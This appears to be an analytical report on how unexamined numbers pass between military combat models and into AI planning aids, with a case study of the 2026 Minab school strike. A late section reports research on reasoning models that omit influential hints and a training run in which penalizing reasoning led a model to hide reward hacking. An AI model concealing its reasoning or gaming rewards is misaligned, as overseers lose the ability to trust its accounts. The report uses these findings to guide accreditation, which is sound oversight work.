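A computerized version of Quick Game became ATLAS, a model of theater-wide war, and by 1969 ATLAS was the battle model in an Army force-planning system. Its numbers trace back to 20 successful advances made under friendly air superiority and to Hulse's judgment about how to generalize from them. A reviewer who examined the two papers in 1973 called them rough, hasty efforts that others had used far beyond their authors' intent.

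Most of the changes would have seemed reasonable to the people who made them. A war-gamer wants rates per hour, and a computer needs a single value where a human umpire can use a range. Only the confusion of battalions with divisions was plainly a mistake, and it happened because the manual didn't specify which was meant.

GAO found that the rates of advance in use by 1980 differed by factors of three to five among NATO countries, and even among organizations in the same country. An attacker takes 20 days to cover 100 miles at 5 miles a day, but only five days at 20 miles a day. NATO's planners depended on these rates to estimate how much time they would have to call up reserves and which airfields they would still hold when reinforcements arrived.

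### How numbers pass from one model to another

Analysts also took numbers from more detailed models. Low describes a chain that began with CARMONETTE, which simulates combat shot by shot between units of up to about battalion size. Analysts ran it many times and used a program called COMANEX to fit Lanchester-type equations to the casualties. They then used the fitted equations for forces of other sizes in a division-level war game, and the chain extended up to ATLAS. The attrition coefficients in the larger models therefore summarized the results of another simulation.

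Calibration of this kind is sensible if the detailed model is right. CARMONETTE represented infantry as groups of soldiers who all carried out orders in the same way. GAO also reports that when the Army compared the model's predictions with a field trial of antitank missiles, the digital terrain produced significant errors about who could see whom. Soldiers can't shoot at targets they can't see, so such errors would change the predicted casualties, and the fitting program would carry them into a coefficient that looked like a property of the weapons. In 1991, Davis and Blumenthal reported that parameters passed on in this way from detailed, officially accepted models often led to loss rates far higher than any in history.

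Taylor (1997), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, describes a less obvious way for a number to go wrong. Trevor Dupuy, a retired Army colonel who studied historical battles, scored weapons by his own method, used the scores to calculate the force ratio in each battle, and then worked out how casualties had varied with that ratio. He knew his scoring was arbitrary but thought this did little harm as long as he used the same scores throughout. Other modelers took over historical casualty curves without the matching scores. TACWAR, which the Joint Staff and nearly all the major regional commands used in the 1990s, read casualties from curves of the kind in ATLAS, using force ratios from a different scoring method.

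Suppose one side has 1,000 rifles and 20 tanks and the other has 1,000 rifles. If a tank is worth 50 rifles, the force ratio is two to one. If a tank is worth 100, the ratio is three to one, and the analyst reads the casualties from a different point on the curve. The casualty estimate can therefore be wrong even if neither tank score is. Taylor showed only that nobody had demonstrated that TACWAR's casualty estimates were still valid after the switch, not that the estimates were bad.

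The most familiar inherited number in land warfare is the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The Dupuy Institute's *Engaging the Phalanx* collects three versions of what the rule implies about casualties. If 3,000 soldiers attack 1,000 of equal quality and the defender loses 100, the attacker loses about 33 under the Army's 1958 manual for umpires and 100 under a 1967 version for armored forces. Under a version that RAND published in 1992, for a defender in prepared positions on mixed terrain, both sides lose the same fraction, so the attacker loses 300. An analyst who applies "the three-to-one rule" could mean any of these, and the highest estimate is nine times the lowest.

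Inherited numbers also survived because of how organizations chose new models. Davis and Blumenthal wrote that military offices often accepted a model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. A developer who corrected an inherited error would fail that test because the model's answers would change.

### The critiques of 1975, 1980 and 1991

Analysts inside the defense community complained about this early. Shubik and Brewer's 1972 survey for RAND, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), found that most of the models and games they sampled relied on "a very slender intellectual investment in fundamental knowledge". If no other money was available, they favored a significant cut in all spending on models to pay for basic research.

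*Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), also written for RAND, examined how the United States studied its conventional forces and critically reviewed firepower scores. Stockfisch wanted a major transfer of talent from building models to empirical work, including operational tests of weapons. In a paper the following year, he wrote that engineers could measure a small improvement in a weapon's technical performance, but that its value in combat was "obscure, if not unknown" for lack of adequate testing. Without that testing, a modeler who gives a weapon a higher score for its longer range is guessing how much the extra range helps in combat.

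GAO took up the argument in a 1980 report with the same main title. Its staff reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles, interviewed officials and contractors, and compared four theater-level models that the Defense Department used or planned to use for force planning. They found that the models differed in which forces they counted as fighting in a given sector. One included an entire division's firepower, another included only the units next to the front line, and CEM resolved the fighting brigade by brigade. GAO asked whether anyone could expect consistent results from them.

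One of its examples was a decision about how many tanks to keep in reserve for a war. A single analyst in the Secretary of Defense's office had controlled the whole study, using a model with no documentation. The Joint Chiefs and the Army used different models, so nobody could compare the study's answer directly with theirs.

GAO wanted decision-makers to insist on models whose assumptions they could see and whose data somebody had checked. It also wanted historical research into persistent patterns in combat, followed by experiments on ranges with instruments that record movement and fire. It argued for starting with history because, if the record contained no patterns, no quantitative theory of war existed and models could not assist anybody's judgment. The department replied that its existing structure and directives were satisfactory, much as it had told GAO in the early 1970s.

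Davis and Blumenthal's paper instead grew out of a December 1989 workshop at RAND, where senior scientists from RAND, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory discussed models they had built and used. One example came from 1989, when NATO needed to know the smallest force that could still hold its front if both sides cut their forces. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and at first the analysts did not mention that they disagreed. They relied on rules of thumb about how much ground a division can cover, which no modern experiment or credible detailed simulation supported.

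The "base of sand" in the paper's title also refers to what modelers left out. Ground-combat simulations calculated losses in elaborate detail but reduced tactics, command and strategy to stereotyped inputs. Davis later argued more sharply that leaving out a factor such as leadership is the same as assuming it has no effect. In a multiplication, an analyst who leaves leadership out because nobody can measure it has set it to exactly 1. In the worked battle under the square law, if better leadership made B's soldiers a quarter more effective, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to about 1.63 and B would win.

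Davis and Blumenthal blamed the lack of an office in charge of the underlying science. They proposed an Office of Military Science that would sponsor historical research, publish comparisons of models and circulate standard data as a starting point rather than approved truth.

Of the three critiques, GAO's offers the firmest evidence about inherited numbers, because it names the documents behind the advance rates and the changes made in each. Davis and Blumenthal gave examples from experience, with what they called minimal structuring, so their paper does not show how common each fault was. But they built models for a living and had little to gain by criticizing them.

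### The modelers' side

Some critics attacked models that nobody used anymore. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, argued that disputes about Lanchester's equations had become a distraction. The large simulations of the 1990s recalculated losses at each step from terrain, preparation, exposed flanks and tactics, rather than using one fixed coefficient for a whole war. If they used a Lanchester equation at all, they applied it to one local fight at a time. Some models, such as IDAHEX and RAND's strategic simulation, represented maneuver as well as head-on attrition.

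Davis and his co-authors also rejected a common argument against the equations, that real soldiers don't satisfy the assumptions from which Lanchester derived them. Teachers derive the ideal gas law by treating molecules as billiard balls bouncing between walls, yet the law works for gases that are nothing like that. Similarly, a simple equation might describe the average of many messy fights. The logic is fair, but physicists can check the gas law in a laboratory, while Davis and his co-authors conceded that nobody knew when the simple combat equations held.

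They also conceded that a coefficient that varies with terrain needs a factor for terrain, and that modelers had estimated many of those factors years earlier, when computers were too slow to run enough good detailed simulations. A more elaborate model can therefore contain more inherited numbers than a simple one. Their remedy was to build families of models at different levels of detail and use each to correct the others, with historical data informing all of them. That would be safer than the one-way chain from CARMONETTE to ATLAS, though models that share a mistaken assumption can still produce matching results.

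The dispute resumed in 2017, when Shawn Woodford, a historian writing for the Dupuy Institute, argued that the "base of sand" problem persisted. He wrote that some current models were old ones with new graphics and code, that the Joint Theater Level Simulation still used Lanchester's equations, and that outsiders could seldom find out what data the models contained. Other models began with measured probabilities of hitting and destroying a target, but multiplied them by factors from judgment or other models. The Institute has a stake in the dispute because it sells a rival model descended from Dupuy's work.

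Three Army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, responded in December 2018 with "Perspectives on Combat Modeling" in *Phalanx*, the magazine of the Military Operations Research Society. They opened by describing such criticism as an attempt to "resurrect" an argument. Christopher Lawrence, the Institute's president, replied in a series of blog posts that an old problem is still a problem if nobody has corrected it, and asked which recent changes had made the criticism obsolete. A reader who told the Institute about the article said it discussed no specific problem or model. If so, it disputed that the criticism was still current but did not answer the questions about Lanchester's equations, judgment-based factors and hidden data.

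More specific answers appeared in the comments under Woodford's article. Woodford had first written that WARSIM, an Army training simulation, used Lanchester's equations. One of its developers, defending the model, replied that it never had, and the Institute corrected the text. The developers had used hit and kill probabilities from unclassified Army data. They lacked the time and staff to compare these with historical results more than occasionally, and considered them good enough for training but not necessarily for prediction. The developer said he had also devised new firepower scores for the simulated units' decisions to fight or retreat, because he "never could find a paper that explained how the army got their scores". Davis and Blumenthal had complained about the same missing provenance in 1991.

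Another commenter wrote that the Army had tested its campaign models since 2007 by checking whether they could reproduce the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This contradicts the claim that nobody compares the models with real combat. It is much weaker evidence that the models can represent a war between equals, because the invasion was a short campaign against a far weaker army.

### Inherited numbers in today's planning tools

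Some of these numbers have moved from analysts' models into the tools that staffs use to plan operations. Under the Army's 2014 staff manual, planners begin developing courses of action by estimating the relative combat power of the two sides. The manual includes a table of "historical" minimum force ratios, which, according to the Dupuy Institute, derives from the three-to-one rule and has no clear historical source. For years the Army's staff college printed firepower scores in student workbooks, and it later put them into spreadsheets. In 2012 it produced another spreadsheet, the Correlation of Forces calculator, which kept the three-to-one tables and added a table that predicts losses from force ratios.

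The calculator's new scores apparently came from work done in 2004 by the Army analysis center where Alt, Morey and Larimer worked. The Institute could not establish how the scores were produced, but thought analysts had probably run a combat model and adjusted the results with factors for unit readiness. The college planned to build the calculator into the software commanders use at their command posts. An AI aid that ranks courses of action could take its scores from such a table.

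The minimum record that the department's 2024 instruction requires cannot correct a bad number. But if the 1958 handbook had included such a record, it could have shown that the rates used in Quick Game came from battalions that had won.

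## Tracing the assumptions inside an AI decision aid

Reviewers could follow Hulse's rates of advance from one manual to the next because each manual printed its table. An AI aid has no such table for most of its assumptions, but an accreditor can still examine what people put into it. For each item, the accreditor records where and when it originated, what its author wanted it for, who last checked it, and what would go wrong if it were false. The original purpose matters as much as the source, since Hulse's rates may have been good enough for the map maneuvers he had in mind.

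### Five places to look

Each layer of an AI aid has a rough counterpart in a combat model.

| Layer | Combat-model counterpart | Record to demand | If no record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | The 52 attacks behind the 1954 advance tables | Who collected and labeled the examples, where and when, and what they left out | Test the aid on fresh cases and approve it only for similar ones |
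| Scoring function | Firepower scores | The formula, its weights and the person who approved them | Turn off the ranking and show each measure separately |
| Standing instructions | Tactics that modelers entered as fixed inputs | The full text, with the author and date of each change | Have the user's staff write new instructions, then retest |
| Simulation | The chain from CARMONETTE to ATLAS | The version, its own accreditation and the sources of its coefficients | Remove predicted losses and chances of success from the display |
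| Databases | Digital terrain and lists of enemy units | The date and last check of each entry, and any other system that holds corrections | Keep the entry out of rankings until somebody checks it |

Outsiders can seldom fill in this table for a military tool. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute the shortage of technical details and test results to security restrictions. Their paper, from South Korea, describes a complete design for a planning aid but reports no tests of it. In their design, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the unit's tasks. Other models turn images, speech and text into a map of the enemy. The software then generates several plans, simulates each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and recommends the best. An error at any stage passes to the next.

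### Training data and labels

Park and colleagues propose to train the simulation on the courses of action that people judge best using tactical discussions, doctrine and records of past combat. Most plans raised in a tactical discussion were never tried in combat, so the label "best" is an officer's opinion, as the first weapon scores in map games were. The accreditor should ask which plans the officers rejected and how often two officers agreed. Two people choosing at random among four plans would agree 25 percent of the time, so if trained officers agree only 40 percent of the time, a model trained on one officer's choices has mostly learned that officer's preferences.

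Records of real battles can also mislead by omitting failures. In 1954, Parsons left out many unsuccessful attacks, and a model trained only on victories cannot learn what distinguishes them from defeats.

Another model in the Korean design estimates where the enemy's undiscovered units are. It is trained on enemy doctrine, which puts command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines so that a commander can tell them apart. But the simulation needs a position for every unit. Unless it treats the estimated units differently, a plan's predicted chance of success will depend partly on guesses, and the percentage won't show how much. The accreditor should find out which edition of the enemy's manuals the developers used and whether the enemy followed it in any recent fighting, since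 an army that fears drones may no longer place its artillery where the manual says.

The vendor of a commercial language model will rarely provide a full list of its training documents, and a reviewer could learn little from a list of billions of pages anyway. The reviewer can more realistically ask for the date on which the training data ends and for the much smaller set of military examples that a contractor added later, but will have to use testing to cover the rest.

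### How plan generators score plans

COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich published in 2024, is an early example of a language model that writes military plans. It took in a description of the mission along with military doctrine, proposed courses of action, and revised them when a person commented. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for a retreat back over a bridge.

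Suppose one plan gets six units across without a fight, and a second also gets six across but destroys eight enemy units and loses eight of its own. Both plans score 60 because the scoring gives friendly and enemy units the same value, though few commanders would consider the plans equal. Goecks and Waytowich also reported each side's casualties, so their readers could see the difference. The points suited their purpose of comparing COA-GPT with other programs in the same scenario. But if a later developer trained a planning aid to maximize those points, the aid would weigh friendly and enemy losses equally, even though no commander had approved that weighting.

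Park and colleagues propose comparing plans by probability of success, expected damage and "reliability", but they do not define reliability or give a formula for combining the three. In one passage the system considers all three together, while in another it selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success. These two rules can produce different recommendations.

For example, plan A has an 80 percent chance of success and would cost 30 percent of the force, while plan B has a 70 percent chance and would cost 10 percent. A simple score would be:

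Score = chance of success − w × fraction of the force lost

The weight w sets how much losses count. The plans tie when 0.80 − 0.30w = 0.70 − 0.10w, which gives w = 0.5. The software ranks A first if w is below 0.5 and B first if it is above. Ranking plans only by their chance of success amounts to setting w to zero, much as leaving leadership out of a combat model amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

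Some assumptions about value never appear in a formula. Steven Feldstein, the former official who spoke to O'Connor, said the military deploys its targeting systems mainly for efficiency, "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible." He was describing how people use the systems rather than how the software computes a ranking, so an accreditor would still need the formula. But a program office that judges a tool by how many targets it generates gives developers little reason to add checks that remove targets.

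### Standing instructions

Developers usually place a block of text ahead of every request to a language model that sets out the model's role and rules. A reviewer can read this layer without technical training. It is also the easiest layer to change, because anyone with access can rewrite a sentence without retraining the model. A one-line instruction to attack only with a three-to-one advantage would bring in the old rule without specifying whether the ratio counts soldiers or firepower.

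Instructions also affect which tasks the model infers from an order. Park and colleagues want the language model to find implied tasks, which the order does not state but the mission requires. For example, an order to seize a hill may imply that the unit must first secure the road to it. Under the doctrine they describe, commanders use their own judgment to identify these tasks. A model told to infer freely may add tasks that nobody wanted, while one given strict instructions may omit the task of securing the road. Park and colleagues say this stage demands the highest precision because a flawed reading of the mission leads to flawed plans.

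If a vendor treats the text as a trade secret, the accreditor can ask that a reviewer be allowed to read it under a confidentiality agreement, or ask for a version of the aid without instructions so that the staff can add its own.

### The simulation behind the plan

For large formations, Park and colleagues would divide the map into squares or hexagons and give each unit a "combat power index" that reflects its weapons and branch. The index is close to a firepower score, and they do not say who would calculate it or from what data. The complaints about light infantry and about adding up weapons that help each other would also apply to it.

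The paper argues that today's rule-based simulations are too simple for modern war and that AI-based ones should replace them. A learned simulation may well capture more detail. But if its developers train it on the results of older simulations, it can keep those simulations' assumptions without the coefficients that a reviewer could have looked up. The accreditor then needs records for both the learned simulation and whatever produced its training data.

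Park and colleagues also suggest using the same AI model for friendly and enemy plans, provided that it has learned enemy doctrine. That would save work, but it could hide a mistake. If the model wrongly treats a marsh as impassable, neither the friendly plan nor the simulated enemy will attack through it, so the friendly plan will look safe on that side. Park and colleagues intend to validate the design through experiments in simulation. If that simulation also treats the marsh as impassable, this would be the easy test that Hodges warned against.

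### The school at Minab

The most serious known case involving an inherited entry in a military database is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what follows comes from satellite images, unnamed officials and reporters.

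The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes how the site changed between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

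The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target information to US commands, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification when they prepared the strike. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported this for CNN in March in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, citing two people who knew the inquiry's first findings. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

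At least one analyst had apparently noticed the change. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The two reports may describe the same event.

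The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence first appeared in satellite images. In that case, its age can't be the whole explanation, because someone who examined it closely could have seen a separate site. The classification was older than the imagery, and apparently nobody had used the imagery to correct it.

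CNN's sources said in July that the military's own systems had warned about old entries. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, names two target databases, MIDB and MARS. Both carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings to move faster. Because Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, the analysts first updated the mobile ones that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, many lower-priority fixed sites still had old entries, some a decade old. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

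The public may not learn soon which parts of this account are right. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that an investigator from outside Central Command had submitted findings in April and the command had held them since. Sources told CNN that nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike and that only a handful of officers could see the interviews. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Later in July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). While the findings remain secret, people who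 run other tools on the same databases can't find out which other entries share the fault.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

The Decoder connects the strike to Maven and reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure shows the military used AI heavily that day, but not that AI selected this building. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

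Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues the opposite. Former military leaders told Semafor that the base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have looked over the target in the day or two before the strike.

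The published evidence favors Semafor's account of where the error began. The classification predates Maven, and according to Just Security, officials have called an AI error unlikely. But investigators were reportedly examining whether AI-assisted mapping tools had repeated the old classification or failed to flag it. Just Security argues that if Maven took in old DIA codes without checking them, it could have given them "a false aura of analytical confidence," though nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

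However the dispute is settled, an aid that reads a target database should show the date of each entry next to the recommendation, and the accreditor should ask which other systems hold corrections and how those corrections reach the database. If CNN's sources are right, a date alone would not have been enough at Minab, because the databases contained warnings and commanders went ahead anyway. Under US targeting doctrine, officers were already supposed to review current intelligence rather than accept an inherited code, according to Just Security.

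The software therefore has to enforce the rule. It could block the ranking of a fixed site until an analyst had logged a check against a recent image, and record the name of anyone who overrode the block. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about 13 analysts working for a week. That is a lot of work just before a war, but analysts could do much of it months earlier because the sites stay in the same place.

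### Asking the model what it assumed

Asking the language model to list its own assumptions could help, but it can't replace this work, because a model can report only what it has information about. For a supply plan, the model might list an open bridge and dry roads, and the staff can check both. If an aid had drawn on the DIA's entry for Minab, it could have listed the assumption that the building was part of a naval base, but it could not have reported a note held in another system.

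Many language models now write out their reasoning before they reply, but this text may also leave out something that did affect the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. The reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

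Both of those models are now old, but training can still make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, as when a program passes its tests without solving the problem. Over the run, words about such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

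Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason for Google's practice of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A military customer could cause the same problem by accident. If officers complain about alarming remarks in an aid's reasoning, and the vendor trains the aid not to make them, the aid may go on doing what the remarks described.

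Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but that the test did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. An accreditor who relied on that model's reasoning at the time could not have known how easily the model could shape it.

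The accreditor should therefore ask the vendor whether any stage of training graded the written reasoning. Keeping records that do not depend on the model's account of itself is also safer. Ordinary software can log which database entries the aid retrieved, the date of each, the version of the instructions and the simulation's losses at each stage of the battle. Park and colleagues want commanders to have something similar, a display of the phase in which each plan gained or lost its advantage. Such logs show what the model received and what the simulation calculated, but not how much weight the model gave to each item. The accreditor can add assumptions from the model's own list to the inventory, but should not leave one out just because the model did not list it.

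### A sample inventory

The entries below are for an invented aid that ranks a brigade's plans of attack. The three-to-one rule and the rate of advance have real histories, but the other entries are made up.

| Assumption | Source | Date | Original purpose | Last check | Effect if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training label:** the plan that instructors marked "best" is the best of four | Staff college instructors | 2018–2021 | Grading students | 2021: two instructors agreed on 55 percent of a sample | The aid repeats the instructors' habits and ranks unfamiliar plans too low |
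| **Scoring weight:** w = 0.3 for losses | A contractor's engineer | March 2025 | A sales demonstration | Never | The aid prefers plan A to plan B, though any weight above 0.5 would reverse the order |
| **Instruction:** attack only at three to one | The Army's staff manual, with no clear historical source | 2014 | Quick estimates of relative combat power | None found | The aid discards workable plans for smaller forces |
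| **Database entry:** building 14 is a barracks | A satellite image | 2015 | A catalog of enemy bases | 2019 | The aid proposes a strike on civilians |
| **Simulation coefficient:** armor advances 15 miles a day against moderate resistance | Hulse's study of 20 successful advances | 1954 | Map maneuvers | 1973: a reviewer called the work rough and hasty | At 5 miles a day, a 100-mile advance takes 20 days instead of about 7 |

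An analyst with a new satellite image could check the entry for building 14 the same day, and the aid should not use the entry until that is done. No image or experiment can determine how much weight the aid should give losses, so the brigade's commander has to choose the weight and sign for it.

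## Comparing a model's answers with real outcomes

An inventory shows where a tool's numbers came from, but a tool with well-sourced numbers can still give wrong answers. To check, an accreditor compares the tool's answers with what actually happened. The comparison is a real test only on cases whose results nobody used to build or tune the tool. Statisticians call these held-out cases, and combat modelers have had very few of them.

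### Fitting Lanchester's laws to the Ardennes and Kursk

For decades, analysts could hardly test Lanchester's laws, because most battle records gave each side's strength only at the start and the end. Such a record supports the square law and the linear law equally well, since an analyst can choose coefficients that make either law match the final strengths. In 1954, Engel had better data for Iwo Jima, with daily figures for the American side but only starting and final strengths for the Japanese. He found that the square law described the losses reasonably well. Dinges (2001) points out in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* that Engel also said other versions of Lanchester's laws could fit. According to Stymfal (2022), analysts have since widely used the square law as the default for large modern battles.

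Two databases made stricter tests possible. One, finished in 1989, covers 33 days of the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945. The other, finished in 1996, covers 15 days of the battle of Kursk in July 1943, and the Dupuy Institute and the Army's analysis center compiled it from German and Russian archives. Both give daily strengths and losses for the two sides. Researchers fitted them with a general equation that includes Lanchester's laws as special cases:

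dB/dt = −a·R^p·B^q and dR/dt = −b·B^p·R^q

The exponent p sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q sets how strongly they depend on its own. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so a side's losses depend only on its own size. This could describe losses from disease or desertion, but it seems implausible for a battle.

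Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, armored carriers and artillery into one strength figure for each side. He took the weights from methods that he said Army analysts commonly used, so even this test of a model relied on numbers from earlier work. He then tried many combinations of coefficients and exponents on 10 of the 33 days and kept the one with the smallest errors. The linear law fitted best. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and counted reinforcements as present from the beginning. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted, and a side's losses depended more on its own strength than on the enemy's.

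Two careful researchers had drawn different laws from the same campaign, and Lucas and Turkes (2004) explained how this could happen in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. They measured the fit for a wide range of exponents and found that many combinations did about equally well, so small choices about the data could greatly change which exponents fitted best. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well.

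The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 if an equation reproduces every day's losses exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average loss every day. The values below come from Dinges and from *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), which summarizes the earlier studies.

| Data | Linear law | Logarithmic law | Square law | Averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
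| Ardennes, weighted strengths | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | 0 |
| Kursk, all units | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | 0 |
| Kursk, only units that were fighting | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Kursk, fighting units, divided into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

For the third row, Dinges left out units that were not fighting on a given day. This greatly improved the fit, and the square law, the usual default, did worst. His best result counted a tank the same as a soldier, which does not support the elaborate weapon scores that models used. In the last row, Lucas and Dinges divided the German side of the battle into phases, such as attacking prepared defenses or withdrawing. All three laws then did well, but so did a forecast that used only the average loss in each phase. Knowing the kind of fighting improved the forecast, and Lanchester's equations added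 almost nothing to it.

The choice between the square law and the linear law matters when an analyst uses coefficients from one battle to predict another. Lucas and Turkes concluded that "it does not matter which of these laws you use", provided that the analyst has the right coefficients, but that holds only for the battle that supplied them. Say that 800 Blue soldiers put 40 of 1,000 Red soldiers out of action in a day. The square law matches this result exactly with a coefficient of 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05, and so does the linear law with 40 ÷ (800 × 1,000) = 0.00005. If 1,600 Blue soldiers then meet 500 Red ones, the square law predicts 80 Red losses and the linear law predicts 40.

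In an earlier thesis, Turkes took the parameters that Bracken and Fricker had found for the Ardennes and applied them to Kursk, where they did not fit. This was a harder test than any of the fits in the table, because the parameters came from one battle and were tested on another.

To find out why the laws failed, Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the tons of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers in the fight. The product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, which is roughly what the linear law implies if the amount of shooting matters. But on most days the amount of ammunition fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so headcount was a poor measure of the shooting. This explanation is plausible, although they found it by searching the same two weeks of data after the standard laws had failed, and it needs to be confirmed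 with data from another battle.

They also considered a problem that affects any study of outcomes. Commanders send more troops where they expect heavy losses, so a side's numbers and losses can rise together even if the extra troops did not cause the extra losses. The researchers doubted that this explained the Kursk results, but a historian with only the daily totals can hardly rule it out.

### Testing a model and fitting it

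The Army Concepts Analysis Agency went beyond single equations in its Ardennes Campaign Simulation study, which tested its theater model against the Ardennes campaign. This can be a harder test than fitting a curve, because the simulation's coefficients are already set and it has to reproduce the course of the campaign as well as the losses. That is true only if the analysts leave the coefficients alone. If they adjust the rate of advance until the simulated Germans stop where the real ones did, the match shows little more than that the model has enough adjustable numbers.

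In 1996 and 1997, the Dupuy Institute tested its own model, Trevor Dupuy's Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, on 76 small engagements fought between 1918 and 1983. Dupuy had built the model's predecessor mainly from divisional battles, and nobody had validated the current model for battalions. For each engagement, the staff entered the historical forces and ran the model twice (Lawrence 1997, *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*).

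In the first run, both sides had the same Combat Effectiveness Value, a multiplier for how well one side's troops fight compared with the other's. The staff then compared the model's result with the real one, worked out what multiplier would have explained the difference, and used it in the second run. The model gave the correct outcome in 75 percent of engagements on the first run and 90 percent on the second, excluding those from the First World War, for which Dupuy had not designed the model.

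Only the 75 percent figure measures prediction. The second run used a number calculated from the known outcome. This is like timing today's drive, adjusting a driving-time app's traffic factor to match, and then using the app to predict the same drive. Lawrence acknowledged that the numbers had been "juggled" and wrote that the exercise would be meaningless unless the multipliers were fairly consistent for the same pair of armies.

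He therefore listed them. American troops had an average advantage of 1.6 over the North Vietnamese army in three engagements and 1.8 over the Viet Cong in six. These averages are plausible, but they don't show that a value taken from some of the engagements predicts the others. The Institute could have tested this by calculating the American advantage from three of the Viet Cong engagements and using it, unchanged, in the other three.

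The multiplier also depended on an unwritten staff rule. The model calculated the multiplier in two ways and averaged the results, which sometimes gave both sides a value above 1, implying that each fought better than the other. The staff used their rule in these cases. For an engagement at Mediah Farm, one way of combining the values made the Americans 4.13 times as effective as their opponents, while the staff's rule gave 1.58. Lawrence called 1.58 more reasonable but said he wasn't satisfied with the method.

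Even the first run had weaknesses as a test. The staff used whatever engagements were conveniently available and had to estimate some of the enemy's strengths and losses, especially for Vietnam. Of the original 74 engagements, Lawrence marked only 35 as never used for validation. Another 37 had appeared in the older model's database or in earlier studies with one of the two models. The Institute also had a commercial interest in the result. But Dupuy had died before the tests began, the people who ran them had not designed the model, and the Institute published the bad results, including a score of 57 percent for the First World War, along with the good ones.

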